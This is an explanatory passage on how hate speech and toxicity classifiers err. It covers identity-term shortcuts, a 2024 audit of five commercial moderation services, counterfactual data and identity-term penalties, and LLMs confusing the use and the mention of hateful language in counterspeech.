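T is the set of templates, and e_tg is 1 if the model gets template t wrong for group g and 0 otherwise. A template that the model gets wrong for every group contributes nothing. One that it gets wrong only for women contributes 1 to the sum for women.

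On the hateful templates, the excess error for women was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4, 4.4 for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. MiniMax's 0.6 could be due to chance. The rationales suggest that Hy4 made more errors for women because it read some attacks on them as personal. It called "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike of a specific individual, but it called the same sentence about trans people hate speech against a group. Hy4 missed 30 templates for women that it got right for other groups. In 22 of them, it either denied that the message attacked a group or treated the message as personal, but cited protected status in a rationale for another group.

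Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt didn't eliminate the excess error for women, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess error for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4's excess error for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 now classified some attacks on immigrants as not hateful on the grounds that the definition left them out.

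Wang and Song conclude that the models apply a different standard to women. Their conclusion assumes the sentences differ only in the group named, which is doubtful for some templates. "Woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, so "I really am just going to murder that woman" may threaten someone who happens to be a woman. "That trans person" draws attention to the characteristic. But this can't explain every case, since Hy4 also passed "Women are just so sickening," which is about women as a group. The rationales are weaker evidence than the verdicts, because a language model's explanation need not describe how it reached its answer.

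The same method can also show that an apparent bias comes from the test. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless messages about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 wrongly flagged messages about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for some groups but not others. When the comparison was limited to identical templates, the excess was only 3.6 points.

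### From test results to a real platform

HateCheck's messages average nine words, and 69% of them are hateful. Perspective's overall accuracy of 76.6% on them is therefore no estimate of its accuracy on a website. To estimate a false positive rate for a website, the operator has to combine the error rate r_k for each type of harmless message with that type's share p_k of all harmless messages:

false positive rate = Σ_k p_k × r_k

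In the platform example, this is 2.02% × 20% + 97.98% × 0.5%, or about 0.9%. A functional test gives a rough value for r_k if the test messages resemble real ones. It doesn't measure p_k, which will be much higher in a forum for abuse survivors than in one for gardeners.

Precision also depends on how common harmful messages are, which operators often don't know. They can't find out by counting the filter's flags, because that count leaves out the harmful messages the filter missed. People have to label a random sample to estimate it, and at a prevalence of 0.2% they would find about two harmful messages in every thousand.

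Some apparent errors are disagreements about definitions. All four models in Wang and Song's study got the same 26 HateCheck messages wrong, about ten times the number expected if their errors were unrelated. Of these, 24 targeted an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels that message non-hateful, but a toxicity filter should flag it.

Results also depend on the threshold. HateCheck used 0.5 for Perspective, while the comment software described earlier warns users at 0.8. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often chose thresholds without explanation or didn't report them. The paper also disputes that the score measures how many readers would consider a comment toxic, contrary to the explanation on GitHub that 0.8 means eight readers in ten. Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which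 half the comments were toxic.

That makes a score easy to misread on a real website. Suppose a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in the balanced collection, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 1% of a website's comments are toxic, and its toxic and non-toxic comments otherwise resemble those in the collection, the odds for a comment with that score become 4 × (0.01/0.99), or about 0.04, which is about a 4% chance of toxicity.

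### Repeating a measurement

Researchers can repeat a test only if the classifier is still available and unchanged. Jigsaw retrained Perspective periodically and gave users no way to keep the old version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on about 99,000 sentence beginnings that researchers use to provoke toxic text from language models. Perspective had scored 21,744 of them above 0.5 before September 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023.

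The fall could mean that Perspective had stopped flagging harmless texts, started missing toxic ones, or both, and the scores can't show which without human labels. Comparisons between language models can still be misleading if Perspective scored one model's output before an update and another's afterwards. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public ranking that had been running for only about six months, one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place for low toxicity.

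They advise researchers to publish the date of every score and to rescore old texts whenever they compare them with new ones. Anyone maintaining a ranking should also keep a control set of texts and rescore everything if the control set's scores change. Rescoring will become impossible when Perspective closes after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says that demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it isn't offering users direct help moving to another service.

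Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data for such models in 29. To preserve some of this evidence, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections. Other researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. But they can't add "never" to one of those texts, or swap an identity term, and see how Perspective would have scored the result. New functional tests, contrast sets and Shapley values all require a working classifier.

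The available replacements for Perspective have similar problems. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that Detoxify, a free alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change over time, as Perspective did. Some guard models use a definition of harm written in the prompt, so researchers have to record the prompt as well as the model. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how classifiers treat reclaimed slurs, found low agreement between human judgement and the outputs of both specialised moderation models and general language models. The systems with the most open policies were the easiest to adjust.

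Until there is a better replacement, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues recommend downloadable models with clearly marked versions. A saved copy will give the same text the same score next year, which makes results repeatable. It will also make the same mistakes, and it won't be updated for the slurs and coded language that people invent in the meantime.

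## How training data turn single words into signs of harm

The main alternative to the explanation based on opposites is that classifiers learn shortcuts, such as treating the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. These shortcuts could also cause errors that involve no opposites.

### How a word gets its weight

Wikipedia's editors discuss articles on talk pages, and Lucas Dixon and colleagues used a collection of these comments in 2018 to study toxicity classifiers. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022), in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, cite a finding that 58% of the comments containing "gay" in this collection had a toxic label, compared with 10% of all comments. Here is an invented sample of 10,000 comments with those proportions:

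| | Toxic | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| With "gay" | 58 | 42 |
| Without "gay" | 942 | 8,958 |

Take a classifier whose only input is 1 if a comment contains "gay" and 0 otherwise. It multiplies the input by a weight w, adds a constant b and converts the total to a score. The values that fit the table best are

b = log(942 / 8,958) = −2.25

w = log[(58 × 8,958) / (42 × 942)] = 2.58

A comment with the word "gay" has a total of 0.33, which gives a score of 0.58, while a comment without it scores 0.09. If the other words have no weight, "She makes me happy to be gay" also scores 0.58 and is flagged at a threshold of 0.5. It would not be flagged at a threshold of 0.8 unless other words raised its score, and one more word with a weight of 1.1 would be enough.

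This classifier gives each word its own input instead of using learned word vectors. This is equivalent to giving each word a vector at right angles to every other word's, so "gay" has a cosine of 0 with every insult, yet it still gets a weight of 2.58. Moving the vectors of words with opposite meanings apart would not change the four counts in the table, but adding about 510 harmless comments containing "gay" would reduce its weight to zero.

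However, word vectors can spread a shortcut from one word to another. If "lesbian" never occurs in the labelled comments but its vector is close to that of "gay", a classifier that scores vectors will give the two words similar scores.

An encoder could learn which words around "gay" make a comment abusive, but it may do well on its training data without learning this. In HateXplain, a collection of short, mostly explicit posts, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences with a neutral identity term had a hate label. For terms that refer to Muslims, the figure was 97%. A classifier that flagged every sentence with one of those terms would match the labels 97% of the time, and it would have only the remaining 3% to learn the difference from.

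### Where the skew comes from

Hateful messages are rare, so most researchers search for slurs, swear words or hostile hashtags rather than collecting messages at random. *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage* (Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths, 2020) lists 23 major collections of abusive language and similar behaviour, 15 of them gathered by keyword.

The keyword alone is a poor guide to harm. The same researchers collected 39,811 Reddit comments that contained one of three slurs, deliberately including communities that support the targeted groups. Their annotators found only 52% of the comments derogatory. A collection that leaves out such communities will contain fewer harmless uses.

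Keyword searches can also pick up words that have nothing to do with hate. In a collection of 16,000 tweets about racism and sexism, "football", "announcer" and "commentator" are among the words most strongly associated with hateful tweets. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that one person wrote 70% of the sexist tweets in this collection and one person wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by recognising the subjects that one or two people write about most.

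Classifiers misread identity terms more systematically, because people who attack a group usually name it, while its members often have no reason to in ordinary conversation. Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that classifiers wrongly learn to treat these terms as signs of toxicity when the terms are over-represented in abusive training examples. They proposed testing for this with artificial sentences such as "Being gay is great".

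The labels on text written in dialect may themselves be wrong. Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that features of African American English correlated with toxic labels in widely used datasets. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites the same research for a false positive rate as high as 46%. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found bias against the dialect in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets.

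Sap and colleagues also found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* therefore treats the original labels as mistakes. That may be right for many tweets, but *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* warns that telling annotators about dialect or race can strengthen their prejudices.

Toxicity labels also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. For anti-Black language, Perspective's scores matched these annotators' ratings better than other annotators' ratings.

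Skewed samples and wrong labels need different remedies. If the comments containing "gay" are all labeled correctly but too many are abusive, adding harmless examples will help. If annotators misread a dialect, adding examples labeled by the same annotators will repeat the error, and a test set with such labels will count the classifier's mistakes as correct answers. Correcting the labels might not be enough, since a classifier can still exaggerate any remaining association between dialect and abuse in the sample.

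### Five commercial services in 2024

The audit by Hartmann and colleagues is the broadest evidence on whether commercial filters have learned such shortcuts. They sent about five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perspective between March and August 2024. They ran the tests of error rates and identity terms twice, a few months apart, and got consistent results.

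The audit covered four datasets. ToxiGen (7,800 texts in the audit) and SBIC (33,000 texts about social stereotypes) contain mostly implicit hate, which insults a group without slurs or threats. HateXplain (14,000 texts) and Civil Comments (50,000 longer comments) are more explicit. The table gives the percentage of harmless texts that each service flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful texts that it missed.

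| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2 / 51.9 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 7.5 / 8.1 |
| Google | 39.1 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 58.4 / 1.8 |
| Microsoft | 16.4 / 63.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 20.4 / 28.1 |
| OpenAI | 5.6 / 33.2 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 17.1 / 25.6 |
| Perspective | 1.2 / 75.4 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 3.3 / 20.9 |

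OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is doubtful. The audit reports an accuracy of 70.3% on that test, but with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, the two error rates would give 80.6%. The other four services' error rates on ToxiGen are consistent with their accuracies. If OpenAI's accuracy and false positive rate are right, the service missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

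All five services wrongly flagged more harmless texts on HateXplain than on any other dataset, and missed a greater share of the hate on ToxiGen and SBIC than on HateXplain. Classifiers that rely on telltale words would produce this pattern, because they would miss hateful statements that lack those words and flag harmless posts that contain them.

The results also suggest that a service does best on data like its training data. Perspective's AUC was 97.2% on Civil Comments, which its developer Jigsaw published, but 70.2 to 82.9% on the other three datasets. Jigsaw's documentation reports 97 to 99% on its own test set.

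Google's service had extreme results for some groups. It flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 statements about Jewish people, although 200 of them were harmless. A shortcut based on identity terms could produce this result, but so could the audit's choice of scores. Google returns separate scores for topics such as religion, health and finance, and the audit lists these topics among its hate speech categories. For each text, the researchers used the highest score that they considered relevant. If they included the topic scores, any statement about Jews might get a high score for religion, and any statement about disability a high score for health. Including the finance score would also explain why "tax" was among the words that contributed most to Google's false positives.

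### What happens when only the group changes

The researchers also replaced identity terms in sentences and compared the scores. They used 34 terms, 25,738 pairs of artificial sentences based on those of Dixon and colleagues, and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain. "Being Muslim is fun" scored an average of 0.42 across the services, compared with 0.36 for "Being Christian is fun".

Terms for LGBTQ+ people raised the score on every service and in both sets of sentences. The effect was much larger for "gay" (0.24) than for the broader label "LGBTQ+" (0.05), which suggests that the services had learned to respond to the word itself as well as to the group. Amazon had the largest differences for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI had the smallest differences overall.

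The differences were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones because of the formula for the score. Adding 2.58 to a total of −2.25 raises the score from 0.09 to 0.58, but adding it to a total of 2 raises the score only from 0.88 to 0.99. An identity term therefore distorts the score most in sentences that contain no other sign of abuse.

For some groups the difference went the other way. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, and "Being White is fun" scored 0.33. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the services were trained on too few hateful examples about Asian and Latino people, which would also help explain why the services missed more hate against these groups. But a swap only shows the difference between two terms, and "white" may itself raise the score because it is common in racist writing.

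Google's service wrongly flagged many statements about Muslims but showed little bias when the researchers swapped "Muslim" for "Christian", which puzzled them. If the audit counted the score for religion, the small difference is easy to explain, because both versions of the sentence are about religion.

### The words and causes behind the errors

The researchers calculated Shapley values, which divide a score among the words of a message, for the misclassified texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain. Identity terms were prominent in the false positives. On ToxiGen, the five words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". For Google, 26 of the top 50 words were identity terms.

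Positive words, by contrast, helped hateful statements go undetected. "Lucky" was among the top five such words for OpenAI, Google and Perspective, "health" for OpenAI and Microsoft, and "brave" for Amazon. An insult phrased as a compliment can go undetected for the same reason, since each friendly word lowers the total score.

The researchers calculated the values in these lists only for errors, so we can't tell whether "gay" raises scores just as much in messages that the services classify correctly. The swapped sentences are better evidence of a shortcut, because the rest of the message stays the same.

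Two of the researchers then read a random 5% of the errors, 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives, and assigned each a cause. The table shows the percentage of false positives assigned to each cause.

| Cause | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 18 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16 | 35 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
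| Slur in a harmless use | 16 | 5 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| Counterspeech | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Dialect | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Reclaimed slur | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Abuse of an unprotected target | 4 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Profanity | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Negation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Text hateful after all | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| Coder unsure | 10 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 11 |

Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 6 to 27% of the false positives, and negation accounted for 0 to 5%. Implicit hate was the largest category of false negatives. Another 8 to 15% of the false negatives referred to the target by an unusual name or a paraphrase, and 4 to 9% contained positive words.

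It would be a mistake to conclude that the services handle negation well. These percentages are shares of all errors, and a share depends on how many messages of each kind the dataset contains. Here is an invented test with 1,000 harmless messages:

| Harmless messages | Number | Wrongly flagged | Error rate | Share of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate | 5 | 5 | 100% | 5% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 200 | 20 | 10% | 20% |
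| Other | 795 | 75 | 9.4% | 75% |

This filter fails on every negated message, but negation accounts for only 5% of its false positives. Perspective's 5% in the audit is therefore compatible with its 2020 HateCheck result, in which it wrongly flagged 96% of messages that negated a hateful statement. Calculating the error rate on negated messages would require a count of all such messages in the audit's data, including those the services classified correctly.

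The coding method may also have missed some negation failures. The coders used Shapley values as a guide, and one sign of a neutral mention was that only the group's name had raised the score. If a service ignores the "don't" in "I don't hate gay people", that word contributes nothing to the score and "gay" may contribute a lot, so the negation failure looks like an error about identity.

The codebook adds to the uncertainty because it defines the negation category for false positives as hate expressed by negating something positive. Flagging such a message would be correct, so the definition seems to belong to the false negatives. It is unclear whether the coders followed it. Their agreement on causes was moderate to substantial (0.61 for false positives and 0.59 for false negatives, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

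The audit supports the theory of shortcuts more strongly than the theory of opposites, but it can't prove where the shortcuts came from because the companies don't publish their training data. Röttger and colleagues provide better evidence of where they came from. They used HateCheck to test two BERT models that had the same design but were trained on different tweets, and one wrongly flagged nearly twice as many neutral statements about groups as the other.

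### Rewriting the training examples

If the training data cause the problem, changing them should reduce it. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones and vice versa. The new reviews had to make sense and contain no unnecessary changes. One writer changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

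Linear classifiers had learned to treat "horror" as a negative word and "romantic" as a positive one, although films of either kind can be good or bad. The rewrites correct this by balancing how often these words appear in positive and negative reviews. Suppose "horror" occurs in 30 negative reviews and 10 positive ones. If writers reverse the verdict of all 40 but keep the word, the originals and rewrites together will have it in 40 reviews of each kind, and its weight will shrink to zero.

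The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier and of BERT on ordinary and rewritten test reviews, in percent.

| Training reviews | Linear, ordinary | Linear, rewritten | BERT, ordinary | BERT, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 ordinary | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 ordinary | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 ordinary, 1,700 rewritten | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 19,000 ordinary | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
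| 19,000 ordinary, 1,700 rewritten | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

Replacing half of 3,400 ordinary training reviews with rewrites raised BERT's accuracy by 9 points on rewritten reviews and lowered it by 1.7 points on ordinary ones. The linear classifier gained 33 points on rewritten reviews and lost 1.4 on ordinary ones. When the researchers added the rewrites to 19,000 ordinary reviews, neither classifier lost any accuracy on ordinary reviews.

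Some of the gain may come from recognising the style of the rewrites, since BERT could tell an original from a rewrite 77% of the time. But style can't explain the gains on other kinds of text. Training BERT on the mixed set instead of the same number of ordinary reviews raised its accuracy from 80.0 to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3 to 82.9% on tweets. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) later used a language model to write looser rewrites in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, and found that these sometimes helped sentiment classifiers more than human-written ones.

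The results are less encouraging for hate speech. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained classifiers with and without rewritten examples and tested them on HateCheck and on tweets containing identity terms or gendered words. The table gives BERT's error rates in percent.

| Test | False positives without rewrites | With rewrites | False negatives without rewrites | With rewrites |
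|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36 | 43 | 44 | 24 |
| Sexism, tweets | 16 | 37 | 64 | 33 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24 | 8 | 35 | 13 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32 | 49 | 57 | 41 |

In three of the four tests, BERT missed less abuse but wrongly flagged more harmless messages. A linear classifier's false positives rose in all four. The higher false positive rates don't prove that the rewrites made the classifiers worse at telling abusive messages from harmless ones, because lowering the threshold would also reduce missed abuse and increase false positives. Comparing the AUC before and after would show whether they got worse, but Sen and colleagues report error rates and F-scores, which depend on the threshold.

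Still, some rewrites could strengthen the shortcut of treating a single word as a sign of harm. A writer can make "I hate women" harmless by changing it to "I hate Mondays" or to "I love women". The first change removes the identity term from the harmless version, so the classifier learns to treat "women" as the sign of hate. The second keeps the term and changes the attitude. False positives tended to be highest when the rewrites changed the identity terms, and using a mixture of rewrites reduced false positives without lowering the overall F-score for hate speech.

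The exception in the table fits this explanation. More than half of the rewrites for hate speech changed words that express emotion, and BERT learned from them to classify messages such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful. With the same kind of encoder but different training examples, false positives on HateCheck fell by two-thirds. The improvement might be smaller on another test, because Bertie Vidgen helped create both HateCheck and the training data.

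### Penalising identity terms

Another repair leaves the examples alone and changes what the classifier may learn from them. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They listed 25 identity terms that a simple classifier had treated as signs of hate, and added a penalty for relying on them:

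L = L′ + α Σ_w [φ(w)]²

L′ is the ordinary training loss, which is large when the classifier gets labels wrong. The sum runs over the listed terms in the post, and φ(w) measures how much the term w contributes to the prediction. With α = 0.1, a term that contributes 2 adds 0.4 to the loss, and one that contributes 0.5 adds 0.025. Training therefore pushes the contributions towards zero, and the push is stronger when α is larger.

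To calculate φ(w), the program hides the word and measures how far the score (before its conversion to a value between 0 and 1) falls. It repeats this with different neighbouring words from a language model and averages the results. The average measures how much "Muslim" contributes to the score across many contexts. The classifier can still use the word in combination with particular neighbours, such as an insult.

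Kennedy and colleagues tested this on 1,586 other Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the terms. They assumed that the articles were free of hate speech, apart from quotations, so they counted every flag on an article as a false positive. The table gives percentages averaged over ten training runs. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged.

| Method | Precision, Gab | Recall, Gab | F-score, Gab | Articles wrongly flagged |
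|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 22.2 |
| BERT without the 25 terms | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 10.2 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 16.8 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 9.9 |

The stronger penalty more than halved the false positives on news articles but lowered precision on Gab by nearly 6 points. Deleting the terms from every text reduced false positives by about as much but made the classifier miss more hate. The weaker penalty seems to have no drawback, but its benefit is smaller, and its 1.6-point gain in F-score is within the variation between runs. On sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the stronger penalty reduced the share of articles wrongly flagged from 7.7% to 4.6%, with almost no change in F-score.

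In *Context Reduces Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection Algorithms*, an article from the researchers' university, Dawson (2020) describes the improvement as a rise from 77% to 90% in accuracy at telling hate from non-hate. But those figures cover only the news articles, on which a filter that flagged nothing would have scored 100%.

The penalty did change which words the classifier relied on. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in a ranking of words by their contribution to hate verdicts, and "poisoned" and "infection" rose into the top 20. Their rise makes sense because racists often describe people as a disease. But "stayed" also rose 5,606 places into the top 20. Removing one shortcut may lead the classifier to another that nobody has listed.

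A more general limitation is that the penalty needs a list, so it can't cover the unusual names for groups that the commercial services missed. It also doesn't suit dialect, which involves grammar and many ordinary words. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* instead uses adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict the dialect from the classifier's vectors and the program adjusts the vectors to make those predictions fail. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes a method that corrects labels with the help of the language model GPT-3, which rewrites tweets from one dialect in another.

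Reducing the weight of a word also does not teach a classifier how a writer is using it. Kennedy and colleagues cite a Gab post that reports the criticism Donald Trump received for calling Haiti, El Salvador and Africa "shitholes". That part could come from a news report, but the writer then adds that Trump was only telling the truth. To label the post correctly, the classifier has to recognise that the last sentence endorses the insult in the first.

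## Harmful words in harmless messages, and the reverse

A reply that condemns a racist remark often repeats the remark, and a sneer can consist entirely of compliments. In both cases, the message has the opposite polarity to the one its words suggest. A reader can usually tell this from the message alone, but a filter given the same text may still respond mainly to the individual words.

### Use and mention

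Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word. People can also use or mention whole statements. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a post claiming that "Jews are born greedy" and a reply that begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". The post uses the insult, and the reply mentions it to reject it.

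The reply contains every word of the post, so a filter can't tell them apart by looking for the insult. It has to let the rest of the sentence change the insult's effect. This is the same problem as negation:

- "They are honest." (harmless)
- "They are greedy." (harmful)
- "The claim that they are honest is a myth." (harmful)
- "The claim that they are greedy is a myth." (harmless)

A classifier that adds up a fixed score for each word must get at least one of these wrong, as with "not good" and "not bad". Moving "honest" and "greedy" further apart would not help, because the error does not come from misrepresenting what "greedy" means.

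Mention is harder to recognise than negation because it has no standard marker like "not". A writer can reject a claim by calling it a myth, saying it hurts people or explaining where it came from. Quotation marks would help, but people often leave them out online. A mention can also be harmful, as in "My grandfather always said they were born greedy, and he was right", where the writer attributes the insult to someone else and then endorses it. The filter therefore has to detect both whose claim it is and what the writer thinks of it.

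TikTok's rules exempt counterspeech that doesn't harass anyone. Gligorić and colleagues report that Facebook has advised publishers on how to word counterspeech so that it isn't mistaken for hate speech.

### Counterspeech in a 2024 experiment

To measure the problem, Gligorić and colleagues collected 1,826 pairs of a harmful post and a reply. Some posts were hateful and had replies from human experts. The others spread misinformation about COVID vaccines and had replies from social media users and recruited volunteers. The longest run of words shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.4 words. Two annotators checked 160 of the texts and found that every post in that sample used the harmful language and every reply mentioned it.

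However, at least one label is doubtful. The paper presents one post as a use of misinformation, but the post reports that a South African chief justice called the vaccine "satanic" and then describes such beliefs as delusions. That looks like a mention, and a model that classified it as one would be marked wrong.

The researchers first asked three OpenAI models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4, the best of them, misclassified 20.0% of the mentions of hate as uses, but only 4.4% of the uses as mentions. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the opposite error more often, misclassifying 6.8% of the mentions and 20.0% of the uses. The average of the two rates was similar for both models (12% and 13%), so GPT-4's 20.0% partly reflects a tendency to answer "use" in doubtful cases.

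They then asked the models, along with several ordinary classifiers, whether each text was hate speech. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, trained on ToxiGen | 24.4 | 77.8 |
| Perspective, "identity attack" score | 21.1 | 33.3 |
| RoBERTa, trained on hate speech | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1 | 22.2 |
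| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 20.0 |

HateBERT flagged 24.4% of the replies condemning hate and 22.2% of the hateful posts, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. GPT-4 did much better. It wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies, less than half as many as it had misclassified as using hateful language rather than mentioning it, so it evidently classified some replies as harmless even when it got that distinction wrong. The margins of error are wide, about five to ten points for most of these figures. The percentages are all multiples of one ninetieth, which suggests that the test had only 90 replies to hate and that GPT-4 wrongly flagged eight of them.

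Errors also varied with the group under attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged 14.2% of replies defending Jewish people but only 0.4% of those defending migrants. It also caught 98% of the hate against Jewish people but only 54% of the hate against migrants. The model behaved as if it had a lower threshold for flagging messages about Jewish people than messages about migrants. That explanation doesn't fit every group, though, because the model caught 96% of the hate against disabled people while wrongly flagging only 4% of replies defending them.

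### Whether confusing use with mention causes the false flags

When GPT-4 looked for harmful content, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies that it had mistaken for uses, compared with 4.5% of those that it had correctly recognised as mentions. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that confusion between use and mention carries over into moderation.

These figures combine hate speech with misinformation, and most of the evidence comes from the replies about vaccines (16.0% against 4.2%). For hate speech alone, the figures are 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The association may also arise because some replies are harder to understand than others, leading a model to get both questions wrong.

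Changing the prompt is a better test of cause and effect. The researchers gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, showed it worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. GPT-4 then wrongly flagged 1.6% of replies to hate, down from 8.9%, and still caught 77.6% of hateful posts, compared with 80.0% before. For vaccine misinformation, false flags fell from 10.2% to 4.2%, and the share of misinformation caught fell from 92.0% to 89.6%.

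If the prompt had only made GPT-4 flag fewer messages overall, GPT-4 would probably have missed much more hate. So GPT-4 could distinguish use from mention but didn't do so reliably without being told. The examples alone cut the rate of false flags on replies to hate to 5.0%, and the instruction alone cut it to 5.4%. The researchers did not test step-by-step reasoning without the lesson on use and mention, so we can't tell how much of the remaining improvement came from the reasoning.

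The benefit to a platform depends on how much counterspeech it has. The full prompt prevents about 73 false flags per 1,000 counterspeech replies, but lets through about 24 more of every 1,000 hateful posts. If both kinds of error are equally bad and nothing else changes, the prompt reduces total errors only on platforms with at least one counterspeech reply for every three hateful posts. The trade-off may be worse for weaker models. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the full prompt cut false flags on vaccine replies by 73%, but also cut the misinformation caught by 27%.

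Abusers can also exploit a lenient rule for mentions by presenting an insult as a quotation. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that people sometimes use counterspeech to harass those with opposing political views.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged vaccine replies more often when they contained quotation marks (25%) than when they didn't (10%). The researchers suggest that people quote word for word when the original is especially severe, so the replies with quotation marks contain worse language.

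### Negation has become easier than quotation

HateCheck, the set of functional tests for hate speech, tests negated hate and counterspeech separately, so the classifiers of 2020 can be compared with newer language models on both. For *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) ran the tests on three small open models, using 19 prompts three times each. Most of the prompts included a definition of hate speech. The table shows their average error rates alongside the 2020 results. All the messages are harmless, so every error is a false positive.

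| Classifier | Negated hate | Counterspeech that quotes hate | Counterspeech that refers to hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT 1 (2020) | 87.2 | 73.4 | 70.9 |
| BERT 2 (2020) | 88.0 | 67.1 | 70.2 |
| Perspective (2020) | 96.2 | 84.4 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3-8B (2025) | 37.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Mistral-7B (2025) | 8.3 | 76.6 | 42.1 |
| Flan-T5-XL (2025) | 22.0 | 84.8 | 68.9 |

In 2020, all three classifiers made more errors on negation than on quotation. This pattern was reversed in the 2025 results because errors on negated hate were far less common, while the models still wrongly flagged 77 to 94% of messages that quoted hate to condemn it.

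Mistral flagged three in four of the quotations. A general tendency to flag too much can't explain this, because the model flagged only 0.3% of neutral statements about groups and missed 42% of the messages with implicit insults.

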